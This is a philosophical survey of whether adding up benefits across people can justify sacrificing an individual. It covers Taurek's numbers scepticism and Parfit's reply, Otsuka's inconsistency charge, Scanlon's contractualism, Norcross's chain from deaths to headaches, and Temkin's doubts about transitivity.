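# Non-aggregation and limited aggregation as limits on sacrificing individuals for the greater good

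## How adding up benefits can justify sacrificing a person

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up the benefits or harms to different people and letting the total help decide what to do. Health officials aggregate when they count how many patients each of two treatments would help, and a lifeboat crew does so when it steers towards the wreck with more people aboard. Hardly anyone objects to these cases, but aggregation becomes troubling when one person stands to lose far more than anyone else and the others' smaller benefits add up to more than that loss. If small benefits to different people add up without limit, enough trivial benefits can outweigh one person's life, and the same kind of reasoning that the lifeboat crew used would support letting that person die.

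Utilitarians, who hold that the right act or institution is the one that produces the most well-being overall, accept aggregation in all its forms. For about fifty years, their critics have looked for a principled limit on it. Some have rejected adding up benefits and harms across people altogether, while others have allowed it only for harms of roughly similar seriousness.

### Claims and totals

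Most of this debate relies on the notion of a claim, a person's moral call on an agent to be helped or spared. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) sets out step by step the account of claims given in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014). On this account, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and no one else does. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the help would raise the person's well-being, and the lower the level they would start from.

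Full aggregation (Tomlin's name for it is Pure Aggregation) is then the rule to choose the option with the greatest sum of strength-weighted claims. In symbols, if sᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, the total for an option X is

T(X) = Σ sᵢ, over every person i whom X would help,

and the agent takes the option with the largest T. "Strength-weighted" means that the agent does more than count heads, since a strong claim puts a large number into the total and a weak claim a small one. Voorhoeve's own principle differs from this by one word: he sums only the *relevant* claims, those strong enough next to the strongest claim they compete with.

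Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against paralysis 40, and a claim against a mild headache 0.001. Only the proportions matter. Two claims against paralysis add up to 80, less than the claim against death, but three add up to 120, which is more. A hundred thousand claims against headaches add up to 100, equal to the claim against death, and one more brings the total to 100.001. With that many headaches or more, an agent who follows full aggregation cures them and lets the one person die.

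A milder headache only raises the number of people needed. If its strength is a millionth, it takes just over 100 million headaches to outweigh a death. In general, for a headache of any strength h above zero, n headaches outweigh a death when n is larger than 100/h. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off doesn't prevent this. Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that as long as the extra weight is finite, some number of small pleasures will still exceed it.

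The remaining options are extreme values, which also fail. If a headache counts for zero, an agent has no reason to prevent a million of them, even when she could do so without any sacrifice. If a death counts for infinity, so does any chance of death, and nobody could accept even the slightest risk to a life to prevent any number of paralyses. Anyone who denies that enough headaches can outweigh a death must therefore change which claims are added together or stop adding them.

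### Three sums that can support a sacrifice

People who defend a sacrifice by its total may have quite different totals in mind.

The headache case involves a **sum of small benefits**, meaning trivial gains to very many people. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, gives an everyday example. Raising a speed limit makes life more convenient for many drivers but leads to a few deaths, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that raising it is at least sometimes the better policy.

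A **sum of grave harms prevented** weighs the deaths, or losses comparable to death, that an act prevents against the deaths it causes or allows. Taurek (1977) gives an example in *Should the Numbers Count?* Six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. On the scale above, the totals are 500 for saving the five and 100 for saving the one. Each of the five has as much to lose as the one, so the larger total includes no trivial benefits.

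The **sum over small chances** multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, often the lives of future people. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future lives has an expected benefit of 1,000 lives, or 100,000 points on the scale. Full aggregation would justify the project even if it meant the certain deaths of 999 people today (99,900 points), although their deaths would almost certainly save no one.

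Each of these needs its own test, because a rule that blocks one may allow another. A rule that excludes claims as weak as a headache still counts the five deaths in the drug case. Whether it excludes the claims of the trillion future people depends on how it handles probability. If it discounts each claim by its chance of mattering, the claim shrinks to 0.0000001, ten thousand times weaker than a headache, and is excluded too. But the trillion claims still add up as grave harms if the rule counts each one at full strength.

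Neither treatment is obviously right. According to Tomlin, Michael Otsuka declines to add up the complaints of many people who each run a low risk of death when one other person faces a certain and serious harm. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, appeals to an intuition that supports adding them up, that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to incur a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Each of those risks would be worth 0.0001 on the scale, a tenth of a headache, yet they total 500. The two examples differ in a way that may matter, because if the five million risks are independent, about five of those people will probably die, whereas the fate of the trillion depends on one very unlikely event.

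### Rules that stop some of the adding

Numbers scepticism is the view that the number of people an agent can save is not in itself a reason to save them rather than a smaller group. Taurek holds it partly because, when an agent can save either one person or five others, he can find nothing to tell the one that would show why the five deaths are worse *for him*. On this view, a thousand paralyses count for no more than one, so the sceptic compares one death with many paralyses, or with many headaches, as if there were a single person on each side. Most people would then save the life in both cases. Taurek is more permissive. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs him as denying that we ought to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, which would presumably leave an agent free to prevent either a death or a paralysis.

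The strongest-claim rule, or anti-aggregation, is to help the person with the most at stake, however many others have weaker claims. An agent who follows it saves the dying person in both cases, because that person's claim has a strength of 100 and the competing claims have strengths of only 40 or 0.001. In the drug case, all six claims are equal, so the rule alone doesn't determine what to do.

On limited aggregation, an agent sums weaker claims against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. So three paralyses can outweigh one death, provided that paralysis is close enough to death, but no number of headaches can. Liao and Lim (2024) illustrate this in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* with two people in mortal danger, Ann and Bob. It seems that we should save Ann rather than spare any number of other people lifelong liver spots. But if enough people are about to lose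 both legs, we should save their legs and let Bob die. Full aggregation would have us let both Ann and Bob die if enough other people were affected, while the strongest-claim rule would have us save both.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, reports that people usually think some number of paralyses should take precedence over a death, but no number of migraines should. Voorhoeve starts from a similar pair of judgments. Limited aggregation is attractive mainly because it fits both judgments, but agreement with two intuitions is a fairly weak basis for a rule. Its defenders still need to explain why paralysis is close enough to death and a migraine is not.

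### The separateness of persons

A complaint known as the separateness of persons motivates all three alternatives. Its best-known statement is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971.

A sensible person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, as when she goes to the dentist. If the choice affects nobody else, the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Rawls thinks the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to apply this principle to society as a whole. An impartial spectator imagines everyone's desires as his own, gives each its proper weight, and looks for the arrangement that satisfies the most desire overall. This treats many people as one, so a larger gain to me can outweigh a loss to you, just as a larger gain on Tuesday can outweigh a loss on Monday. Rawls therefore concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction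 between persons."

Rawls argues that if only the total matters, a greater good shared by many could in principle make up for violating the liberty of a few. He grants that utilitarians expect such violations to lower the total under most conditions, at least in a reasonably advanced society. His objection is that the security of the few then depends on whether violating their liberty happens to lower the total.

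The headache example illustrates his point. At one headache a day, one person would take almost 274 years to have 100,001 headaches. But each person in the crowd has only one, so no one experiences the 100.001 points of suffering that outweigh a death.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, traces a family of "individualist" theories to this discontent. On these theories, whether an act is permissible depends only on what it means for single persons, not for groups of them. Some philosophers who still accept limited aggregation claim the same inspiration. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, would count a person's claim if and only if one could sympathize with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. He bases this partly on identifying with each person separately.

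Utilitarians have some good answers to this complaint. It is usually read as a point about compensation: the person in the dentist's chair gets something back for the pain, while the person who dies for other people's benefit gets nothing. Chappell and Meissner reply that the beneficiaries are separate persons too, each with only one life, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts imposing losses on some for the sake of others. This seems right as far as it goes. Whenever an agent cannot save everybody, somebody bears an uncompensated loss, as the thousand people left paralysed do when the agent follows the strongest-claim rule. So the separateness of persons cannot rule out all uncompensated losses, because that would condemn every option in every case discussed so far.

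Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable, the way two ten-dollar bills can replace a twenty. Chappell and Meissner answer that a utilitarian can value each person's happiness as a distinct good and regret each loss for that person's sake. They compare this utilitarian to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others and mourns the one he used. This answers the charge of indifference. But a utilitarian who feels this regret still makes the same choice, and the person he sacrifices, unlike a painting, could have asked him to justify it.

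These replies still leave a demand that the agent be able to justify the choice to each affected person individually, without appealing to a total that nobody experiences. This is a real constraint on argument, and it handles the headaches well, but it is much less clear that it handles the drug case. Zhang notes that if only single persons matter, we have no ready explanation of why two lives should come before one, as most people believe they should. Numbers sceptics accept that result, but many other critics of utilitarianism reject it and have had to look for a way to make numbers count that respects the demand.

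### Choosing whom to rescue and harming someone

In nearly all of these cases the agent decides whom to help, and the person who loses out dies of something the agent did not cause. "Sacrifice" also covers cases in which the agent kills someone, and the same totals do not necessarily settle whether that is justified. Taurek illustrates this by changing his own example so that the drug belongs to David, the one who needs all of it. He writes that if the five attacked David and took the drug, they would be murderers.

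One can agree without sharing his scepticism about numbers. Tomlin observes that a person can accept full aggregation about whom to save and still distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Even if we should cure enough headaches rather than rescue one person, it doesn't follow that we may kill someone to cure the headaches.

To get from the total to the killing takes a further premise, and Norcross supplies a case that brings it into view. A vast number of people have headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person, in which case they will stop at once. The argument for killing has two parts:

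1. With enough headaches, the outcome in which the innocent person dies and the headaches stop is the better one.
2. It is always permissible to bring about an outcome at least as good as any alternative.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, accept the second premise, so Norcross argues that they must either reject the first or agree to the killing. He accepts the killing, and calls the resulting claim "life for headaches". Opponents can reject either premise. Those who believe in a constraint against harming, a moral bar on treating a person in certain ways even when this would produce more good, can grant that the outcome is better and still refuse to kill. Others deny that headaches can add up to outweigh a death, which rejects the first premise without challenging the second.

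That second premise can justify sacrificing a person even if no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Tomlin notes that one could hold a limited-aggregation view about which outcomes are better and still believe in maximizing the good. On the scale above, and if paralysis is close enough to death to count, someone who believed both would kill one person to keep three others from being paralysed, though they would never kill to cure headaches.

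## Taurek's case that the numbers do not count

Taurek arrives at numbers scepticism by disputing the claim that several deaths are worse than one. People who would save the larger group usually combine this claim with the principle that a rescuer who can prevent only one of two bad outcomes should prevent the worse one. In Taurek's drug case, which he takes from Philippa Foot, a rescuer can give the drug either to David or to five others who could share it.

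### From David's permission to everyone's

Most people who would save the five add "other things being equal", and Taurek asks what this covers. If David were about to negotiate a lasting peace, his death would be a greater loss than most. If the drug's owner had promised it to him, the owner would have a special obligation. But if the owner only knows and likes David, that doesn't make David's death a worse event or create an obligation to him. Taurek still thinks the owner may give him the drug, and he suspects that many readers agree.

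If they do, he thinks they have a problem, because a real duty to save five lives should not disappear when the rescuer prefers someone else. An army doctor with five dying soldiers and the last of the army's supply of a drug would not be allowed to give it to a friend from another country just because he liked him better. Since liking David does seem to be enough to justify saving him in the original case, Taurek infers that there was no duty to save the five.

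For readers who think the owner does wrong by favouring David, Taurek turns to a version of the case in which David owns the drug. David may keep it without wronging any of the five, because none of them has a claim on it. Taurek then extends this permission to everyone else. Special obligations aside, a third party can have a duty to spare C a loss rather than B only if B himself would have a duty to accept his own loss to spare C. David has no duty to give up his life for the five, so a third party has no duty to save them instead of him.

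Most of the argument depends on this principle, and Taurek accepts a startling consequence of it. A man may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, so a bystander may save that man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek allows that the losses may differ so much that he would help the person with more to lose. But he thinks that the person with less to lose, if the choice were his, should then prefer that outcome too.

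### Worse for whom?

The rest of Taurek's case concerns the meaning of "worse". He understands what it means for David's death to be worse for David, or for the five deaths to be worse for each of the five, but he says he has no satisfactory account of what it means for an outcome to be simply worse. He also dislikes the implication that anyone who admits one outcome is simply worse must admit that he ought to prefer the other. David would then be morally deficient for preferring to live, which Taurek doesn't believe.

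If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, Taurek would rescue the five because together they are worth five times as much to him as the one. But he cares about people because what happens to each of them matters to that person. His concern is with the loss *to* a person, not the loss *of* a person, and if five people die, none of them loses more because the other four die too. Likewise, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. He says he would still toss a coin if the choice were between saving one person and saving fifty.

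Taurek allows numbers to matter in one kind of case. In his example, a Coast Guard captain can evacuate many people from the north end of a volcanic island or a few from the south. Taurek doesn't deny that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he bases that duty on an agreement among the islanders, who share the ship. If none of them knows where he will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of saving the larger number gives each of them the best chance. They could all accept this policy without believing that the deaths of the few are a smaller evil. The justification fails if a minority knows that it lives in the south, because those people could hold out for an equal chance, a lower premium or some other compensation.

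### What Taurek claimed and what others attribute to him

Readers commonly take Taurek to claim that numbers give no reason to save the many and that a rescuer must give everyone an equal chance. In *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, Lang and Lawlor (2016) call this the standard interpretation and reject it, arguing that equal chances matter a great deal to Taurek but that he defends something weaker than a rule requiring them.

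Taurek does not hold that there is a strict duty to equalize chances. He introduces the coin toss as what he would do "in many such cases", and writes, "Perhaps I could flip a coin." He tosses it only because he has no preference among six strangers. If David, one of the six, is a friend, Taurek gives him the drug without a toss, which a strict duty to equalize chances would forbid. Taurek does not hold the strongest-claim rule either, since he denies that he is arguing for sparing the person in greater pain just because that pain is greater.

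Taurek's view has two versions. In *Save the Five*, Barnett calls people who require a coin toss "randomizing Taurekians" and people who permit either choice outright "simple Taurekians". He draws the simple version from Tyler Doggett, who begins with a choice between two people and holds that a rescuer need not save the happier one or the one who can expect to live longer. On the simple view, the extra lives in a larger group, like the extra years, are a respectable reason to choose that group but do not create a duty to choose it. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, relies on a similar contrast between a duty to act and a reason that merely makes an action intelligible. The simple view is milder than what Taurek wrote, since he says that in themselves the numbers "simply do not count" for him.

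Lang and Lawlor also think that Taurek's case for equal chances should have made him more willing to count numbers. They argue that no single person experiences the fairness of a coin toss, just as no single person experiences five deaths, so judging either requires considering several people together. This is a fair challenge to someone who recognizes only what individuals feel. But a sceptic could compare people's chances and still refuse to add up their losses, because comparison doesn't require addition.

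### Parfit's reply

Parfit goes for the step from David's permission to everyone's. Most people believe that a person may give some priority to his own welfare. Parfit calls such permissions agent-relative, meaning that each person may favour *himself*, which doesn't license a bystander to favour him. He shows what is at stake with three claims that cannot all be true:

- If it costs us nothing either way, we ought to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.
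- We need not save a stranger's life at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save the stranger cannot depend on whether the cost falls on us.

Taurek keeps the last two claims and gives up the first. Parfit thinks nearly everyone would rather give up the last, and Taurek offers them little reason not to. His main support for the last claim is that one person may take the same interest in another's welfare as the other person does. Parfit points out that this might be true of someone we love, but the man whose arm is at stake is a stranger.

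The friendship argument is a little stronger. If David is a mere acquaintance, most people would probably deny that the owner may let five others die to save him. If the owner loves him, his death would be a terrible loss, and the prospect of such a loss can excuse people from duties that a mere preference cannot. Either way, the argument doesn't show that a rescuer who would lose nothing is free to ignore the five.

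Parfit also denies that David must be at fault if the five deaths are the worse outcome, because a person can prefer the worse outcome without being deficient when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice from him. This removes Taurek's reason for denying that the five deaths are worse, though it does not answer someone who finds "worse, period" unintelligible.

Parfit uses an argument about headaches to show that suffering can be summed across people. A person might decide that fifty headaches over their life would be worse than one migraine, because they would suffer more in total. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering, and "sum of suffering" means the same as before. Parfit compares Taurek with C. S. Lewis, who held that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain because no one feels the total. Parfit thinks Lewis confused the factual claim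 that there is no more pain with the moral claim that the extra pain doesn't matter more. In a reply published only in 2021, Taurek maintained that pain cannot be summed across individuals. The factual claim is hard to believe, since a ward with fifty patients in pain surely contains more pain than a ward with one. The headache argument does not refute the moral claim, but that claim needs a separate defence.

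Taurek hoped to support his view that the numbers do not count by calling it a natural extension of a more popular belief, that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare any number of people much smaller ones. Parfit replies that this belief has other explanations. We might give priority to whoever would be worst off, or we might think that the urgency of a claim doesn't always match the badness of the outcome. Either explanation would favor sparing one person agony over sparing many people minor pains, but would still let a million harms outweigh one harm of the same size.

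Parfit's last reply is that saving the larger group gives equal weight to saving each person. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The second sentence follows from the first only with a further premise. If David changed places with one of the five, Parfit's rule would still favour the group of five and Taurek's coin toss would still give everyone the same chance, so neither rule depends on who anyone is. Both are compatible with equal concern for each person, and choosing between them requires some other reason.

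### The charge of inconsistency

In *Skepticism about saving the greater number*, Otsuka (2004) objects that the sceptic cannot even act on her own principles. The sceptic here is anyone who denies a duty to save the greater number from equally serious harm when doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice. Cohen sets out the argument in detail in *Don't Count on Taurek*. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. One pill restores the use of both arms to A, B or C, and further pills do nothing more for them. Susan, the fourth, recovers more slowly but can go on recovering with more pills.

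| Pills for Susan | Susan regains | The others regain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A, B and C: both arms each |
| One | One arm | A and B: both arms each |
| Two | Both arms | A: both arms |
| Three | Both arms and a leg | Nothing |

Otsuka assumes that a sceptic, like most people, will prevent the more serious of two harms when only two people are at stake. Giving Susan no pills is then better than giving her one, because that pill would restore two arms for C but only one for her. By the same reasoning, one pill is better than two, and two are better than three. But giving Susan all three pills would restore three of her limbs, whereas giving her none would restore two each for A, B and C. Because the sceptic refuses to add their gains together, she compares Susan with A alone and gives Susan all three pills. Every option is therefore worse than some other, so the sceptic has no acceptable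 choice.

Cohen reports that Kirsten Meyer's defence weakens the assumption about pairs. On her account, a person has a stronger claim if he starts out worse off, or if his harm is serious and the other person's is not. The four patients start out equally badly off and all stand to gain something serious, so none has the stronger claim and the rescuer should choose at random. This breaks the cycle. Cohen objects that serious harms can still differ enormously. Suppose Spock and Uhura are each falling into a volcano, and Spock would suffer far more because he is half-Vulcan. Captain Kirk can save only one, and it seems clear that he should save Spock.

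Cohen therefore proposes a duty to prevent the significantly greater of two serious harms when both people start out equally well off, and uses it to rebuild the cycle. Three patients would each go from 10 units of suffering to 1 with a single pill. The fourth would go from 10 to 5 with one pill, to 1 with two, and to 0 with three. Each pill relieves 9 units if it goes to one of the three and at most 5 if it goes to the fourth, but all three pills together relieve the fourth of 10. Cohen adds that a sceptic can escape the cycle by giving the larger group a better chance without simply saving it, so the argument works only against people who think numbers make no difference at all.

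Cohen claims that the repaired argument uses no premise that Taurek explicitly rejects, but this seems wrong. Death and the loss of an arm are both serious, and death is significantly worse, yet Taurek says that a bystander may save the arm rather than the life. He therefore rejects the rule for pairs as well as the rule for groups. This makes him consistent, but it commits him to a belief that few other sceptics would want to hold.

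Taurek's view may still lead to a contradiction. He suggests that when one person's loss would be sufficiently greater than another's, the person with less to lose should give way. Suppose a hundredfold difference is enough, and a rescuer has 10,000 pills. Each of 10,000 people would gain 100 units from one pill, while another patient would gain one unit from each pill, up to 10,000. Moving any one pill from this patient to someone else prevents a loss a hundred times greater, so the rescuer should move them all. But the patient then loses 10,000 units while nobody else gains more than 100. The difference is again a hundredfold, so he should have had every pill. Taurek could answer that no one can lose that much, or that no fixed ratio determines when someone should give way.

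A sceptic might also accept some inconsistency. Cohen notes Tim Willenken's argument that common-sense morality produces cycles too. If it does, cycles are not a special problem for Taurek. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, concedes that Taurek cannot keep "better than" transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must be better than Z. He argues that the view can survive this because value may depend on context or have several dimensions. That may save the theory, but it leaves open what a rescuer with three pills should do with them.

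### Strangers and a die

Barnett starts from the much harder to reject premise that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. In Barnett's example, six strangers are in danger. Yesterday, someone rolled a die to decide which one of them would go to a small island while the other five went to a bigger one, and the rescuer doesn't know the result. Sending the ship to the bigger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival.

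Barnett splits the choice into six to answer a sceptic who might say that the rescuer is still free to choose the small island. For each person there are two buttons, one that saves her only if her number came up and one that saves her only if it did not. The second gives her five chances in six instead of one and affects nobody else, so the rescuer should press it. Pressing it for all six has the same result as sending the ship to the bigger island. To meet the objection that a series of choices may differ from a single one, Barnett also offers all 64 combinations at once. Every combination but one leaves somebody with a one-in-six chance that the rescuer could have raised without lowering anyone else's.

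The sceptic can instead agree about the die and say that the duty lapses once the rescuer knows who is on which island. Barnett asks what the rescuer would have to learn. Suppose she finds out that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of surnames. That hardly seems enough to cancel a duty to save five people, and a first name or a photograph seems not much better. The most promising answer is that she must know the six well, as people with particular lives. But then the view no longer covers strangers, such as the people in Taurek's original case.

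Barnett's argument assumes that the rescuer's knowledge counts, rather than that of the people in danger. Taurek might object, since he wants to answer to David, who knows where he is. His southern islanders can also complain because they know where they live. But this objection runs into trouble even when only one person is in danger. If Alex knew which button would save him but could not tell us, we should still press the one with five chances in six of saving him. Barnett's argument is the most damaging reply to Taurek because it supports saving the larger number without adding one person's loss to another's.

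### What the view blocks and what it costs

In rescue cases, numbers scepticism rules out all three of the sums that can support a sacrifice. On this view, a hundred thousand headaches count for no more than one headache, five deaths for no more than one death, and a trillion people's tiny chances of being saved for no more than one such chance. Numbers matter only under the agreement about the ship, because there they improve each person's own prospects.

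But the view removes a justification for saving the greater number without prohibiting it, so a rescuer may still save the five if she prefers them. She may also save the one when a million are on the other side, because Taurek's reasoning about fifty applies equally to larger numbers. If she tosses a coin, about 500,000 people die on average, when she could have limited the deaths to one. Sanders extends the case to a coin toss between one person and ten billion.

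*Counting Years of Life* (Sušnik 2026) suggests that a sceptic can avoid the counterintuitive results and keep the spirit of Taurek's argument by considering how many years each person can expect to live. This partly fits Taurek's outlook, because each person's years are that person's own to lose. Someone of twenty usually has more to lose than someone of eighty, and we can see this without adding across people. To accept this approach, Doggett's simple sceptic would have to give up the idea that a longer expected life creates no duty. But considering years doesn't help when the choice is between saving one twenty-year-old and saving a million. Each has the same number of years to lose, so the million come out ahead only if someone adds their years together, which Taurek refused to do. The rescuer would therefore still toss a coin, or could simply save the one person if they happened to be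 fond of them.

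## Scanlon's transmission room and the comparison of headaches with deaths

Taurek refused to count the numbers even when everyone in danger had the same amount to lose. T. M. Scanlon had the narrower aim of explaining why preventing a serious harm to one person should come before providing trivial benefits to a great many. He based his explanation on contractualism, the general theory of wrongness he set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

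On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement" (quoted in van Gils 2019, *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*). To test whether an act is permissible, we take a principle that would permit it and ask whether anyone the principle burdens could reasonably reject that principle. Every principle burdens somebody, so being burdened isn't enough to make rejection reasonable. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative.

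Scanlon counts only objections that a single person has on her own behalf, because of what a principle would mean for someone in her position. A thousand people can't pool their objections into one, and nobody can object that a principle would lower total happiness. But Scanlon does add up burdens within one life, as van Gils notes, so a person facing a hundred headaches has a stronger objection than a person facing one. Joseph Raz, whom van Gils quotes, says that aggregation first interested Scanlon in contractualism, and that the theory's success depends on how well it handles aggregation.

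### Jones and the World Cup

In Scanlon's best-known example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. If we wait until the match ends, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, even a hundred million.

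Pairwise comparison, in which we compare one person's claim with one other person's at a time, explains why we should rescue Jones. He can object to a principle that requires us to wait, because it would leave him in severe pain for an hour. The viewer with the strongest objection to rescuing him is the one who would lose most by missing fifteen minutes of football. Jones's objection is far stronger than that viewer's, so it is also stronger than every other viewer's. He can therefore reasonably reject the principle, and it would be wrong to leave him there.

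Suppose, on the scale where a death counts as 100, that Jones's hour of pain has a strength of 5 and each viewer's interruption a strength of 0.00001. Full aggregation would rescue him if 400,000 people were watching (a total of 4) and leave him there if a million were (a total of 10). Hart points out that full aggregation would have such consequences even if the small harms were fleeting itches. Pairwise comparison weighs Jones's 5 against each viewer's 0.00001 separately, so the size of the audience doesn't change the result.

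Most people probably agree about Jones, but a rule that only compares one person with another gives much stranger results in other cases. Norcross considers the principle that any harm worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches. If a mild ankle sprain is slightly worse than a headache, the principle implies that one sprain is worse than headaches for billions of people, which he finds wildly implausible. Norcross is ranking outcomes, whereas Scanlon is asking what we owe to one another, but a strict pairwise rule would still require us to prevent the sprain rather than the billions of headaches. Jones's case doesn't show this problem because he has so much more at stake than any viewer.

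Scanlon was aware of the difficulty, and he was inclined to let numbers count when the lesser harm is close enough in seriousness to the greater one. That resolves the case of the sprain, but once numbers count between neighbouring harms, Norcross can argue step by step from a death to headaches.

### The chain

Norcross's argument runs as follows:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations.
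2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
3. The same is true at every further step, with a lesser injury and more people each time, down through broken ankles and mild ankle sprains to mild headaches.
4. "Better than" is transitive, so these comparisons can be joined into one.
5. So one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches.

He also gives a version with only two comparisons. One death is better than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches. Anyone who accepts both comparisons and transitivity must accept that one death is better than ten billion mild headaches.

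In his 1998 paper, Norcross reaches the same conclusion starting from his judgment that one death is better than five million one-in-a-million risks of dying. He also thinks it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. If so, one death is better than five million such headaches.

Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, sets out the four premises of the longer argument, following a version by Dale Dorsey. The first is that a headache is bad, and the second is that bad things that happen to different people can add up. The third, which Dorsey calls continuity, is that for every bad thing there is a lesser one that outweighs it in large enough numbers. The fourth is transitivity.

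John Broome noticed that continuity alone is too weak, because the harms might keep getting smaller without ever becoming as small as a headache. They could fall from 100 to 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, always staying above 50. Schönherr accepts the correction but thinks the basic argument still works, because a chain can be written out that does reach headaches. His example goes from a young person's death to serious migraines seven days a week, then six days, then five, and ends with a barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute.

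### Looking for a weak link

Anyone who accepts transitivity but denies the conclusion must hold that one of the steps is false. Norcross thinks the step from death to a lesser harm is the most likely candidate, because death takes everything from a person. But if no number of lesser harms can outweigh a death, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this can believe it.

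Dorsey puts the threshold at harms that interfere with a person's "global" plans, meaning the major projects and relationships of a life. Death and constant migraines do this, but a mild headache doesn't. Schönherr replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but gets such terrible headaches from the noise that he takes up the flute, his second choice. On Dorsey's view, this would be worse than a month of serious migraines for a million people, if the migraines left their life plans intact. Schönherr finds this absurd, and moving the threshold doesn't seem to help. Wherever Dorsey puts it, one harm will just cross it and another will fall just short, and enough people suffering the second will seem worse than one person suffering the first.

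Hájek and Rabinowicz offer a less abrupt way to break such a chain. Discussing a similar argument in population ethics, they suggest that some of the steps are merely "almost better". One option is almost better than another if nearly all, but not all, permissible rankings put it ahead. Unlike "better than", this relation can run in a circle. Applied to the headaches, it would explain why every step looks convincing although some fail. But any permissible ranking on which a death is worse than any number of headaches must still break the chain somewhere, by treating one case of some harm as at least as bad as any number of cases of the next. The rankings can disagree about where this happens, which makes the break harder to see but not much more plausible.

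### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin finds both the links and the final judgment persuasive, and takes their conflict as a reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. According to a review of his *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks it would be worse for fifty people to suffer from a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. He also recognizes that we take transitivity to be true as a matter of logic or meaning.

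Temkin has another argument, adapted from Stuart Rachels, about one very long life. Two years of excruciating torture are better than four years of slightly milder torture, which are better than eight years of something milder still. After enough steps, the person has a mildly annoying hangnail for tens of millions of years. If "better than" is transitive, the two years of torture are better than the hangnail, but most people would choose the hangnail.

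Norcross doesn't trust this last intuition. Two years in a life of 32 million years are proportional to about 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, and nobody can imagine a hangnail that lasts 32 million years. He also thinks Temkin will have trouble explaining his ranking. If some feature makes the torture worse than any length of hangnail, then as the pain gets milder, some life in the series must be the first to lack that feature. That life should be no worse than the one before it, but Temkin built the series so that every life is worse than the one before.

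Similar doubts apply to judgments about large crowds. *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013), a review of Temkin's book, cites psychological evidence that people tend to undervalue saving large numbers of others from harm. This is a bigger problem for the belief that no number of headaches outweighs a death than for the separate links. We can judge a link by comparing one broken ankle with, say, twenty sprains, and then multiply both sides, but we can't scale down the comparison of a death with headaches in the same way. It is also unclear how many people share the intuitions. When Voorhoeve wrote the review, the only relevant study he knew of had found that a minority of respondents accepted both adding up the moderate harms and refusing to add up the tiny ones. In his 2017 article, he reported a survey in which a substantial majority accepted both.

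Even if the intuitions are sound, giving up transitivity creates a serious problem for anyone who has to act. Norcross describes a runaway trolley with three cars. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each of three tracks. He has three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down one track:

- The left track, where one person will die.
- The middle track, where a million people will break their legs.
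- The right track, where ten billion people will get mild headaches.

Doing nothing is the worst option, because it causes all these harms. But if the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then each button is worse than some other button. So a driver who must never choose an option when a better one is available has no permissible choice.

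### What is better and what we ought to choose

Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve have a less drastic reply. They keep "better than" transitive and deny only that "ought to be chosen over" is. Voorhoeve illustrates this with a choice between curing one young person of a terminal illness, curing 10,000 people of a considerable impairment, and curing several billion of a very slight one. He supposes that claims against the slight impairment are strong enough to count next to claims against the considerable one, but too weak to count next to a claim against death. An agent should then choose as follows:

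| Who the agent can cure | Who she should cure |
|---|---|
| The one or the 10,000 | The 10,000 |
| The 10,000 or the billions | The billions |
| The one or the billions | The one |
| The one, the 10,000 or the billions | The 10,000 |

The first three rows form a circle, but only of choices. According to Voorhoeve, Kamm thinks that curing the billions would disrespect the dying person, because it would fail to honour the fact that he has so much more at stake than anyone else. This is a reason to save him even if doing so doesn't bring about the best outcome. So the agent can leave the billions slightly impaired without claiming that their impairments, taken together, are less bad than one death.

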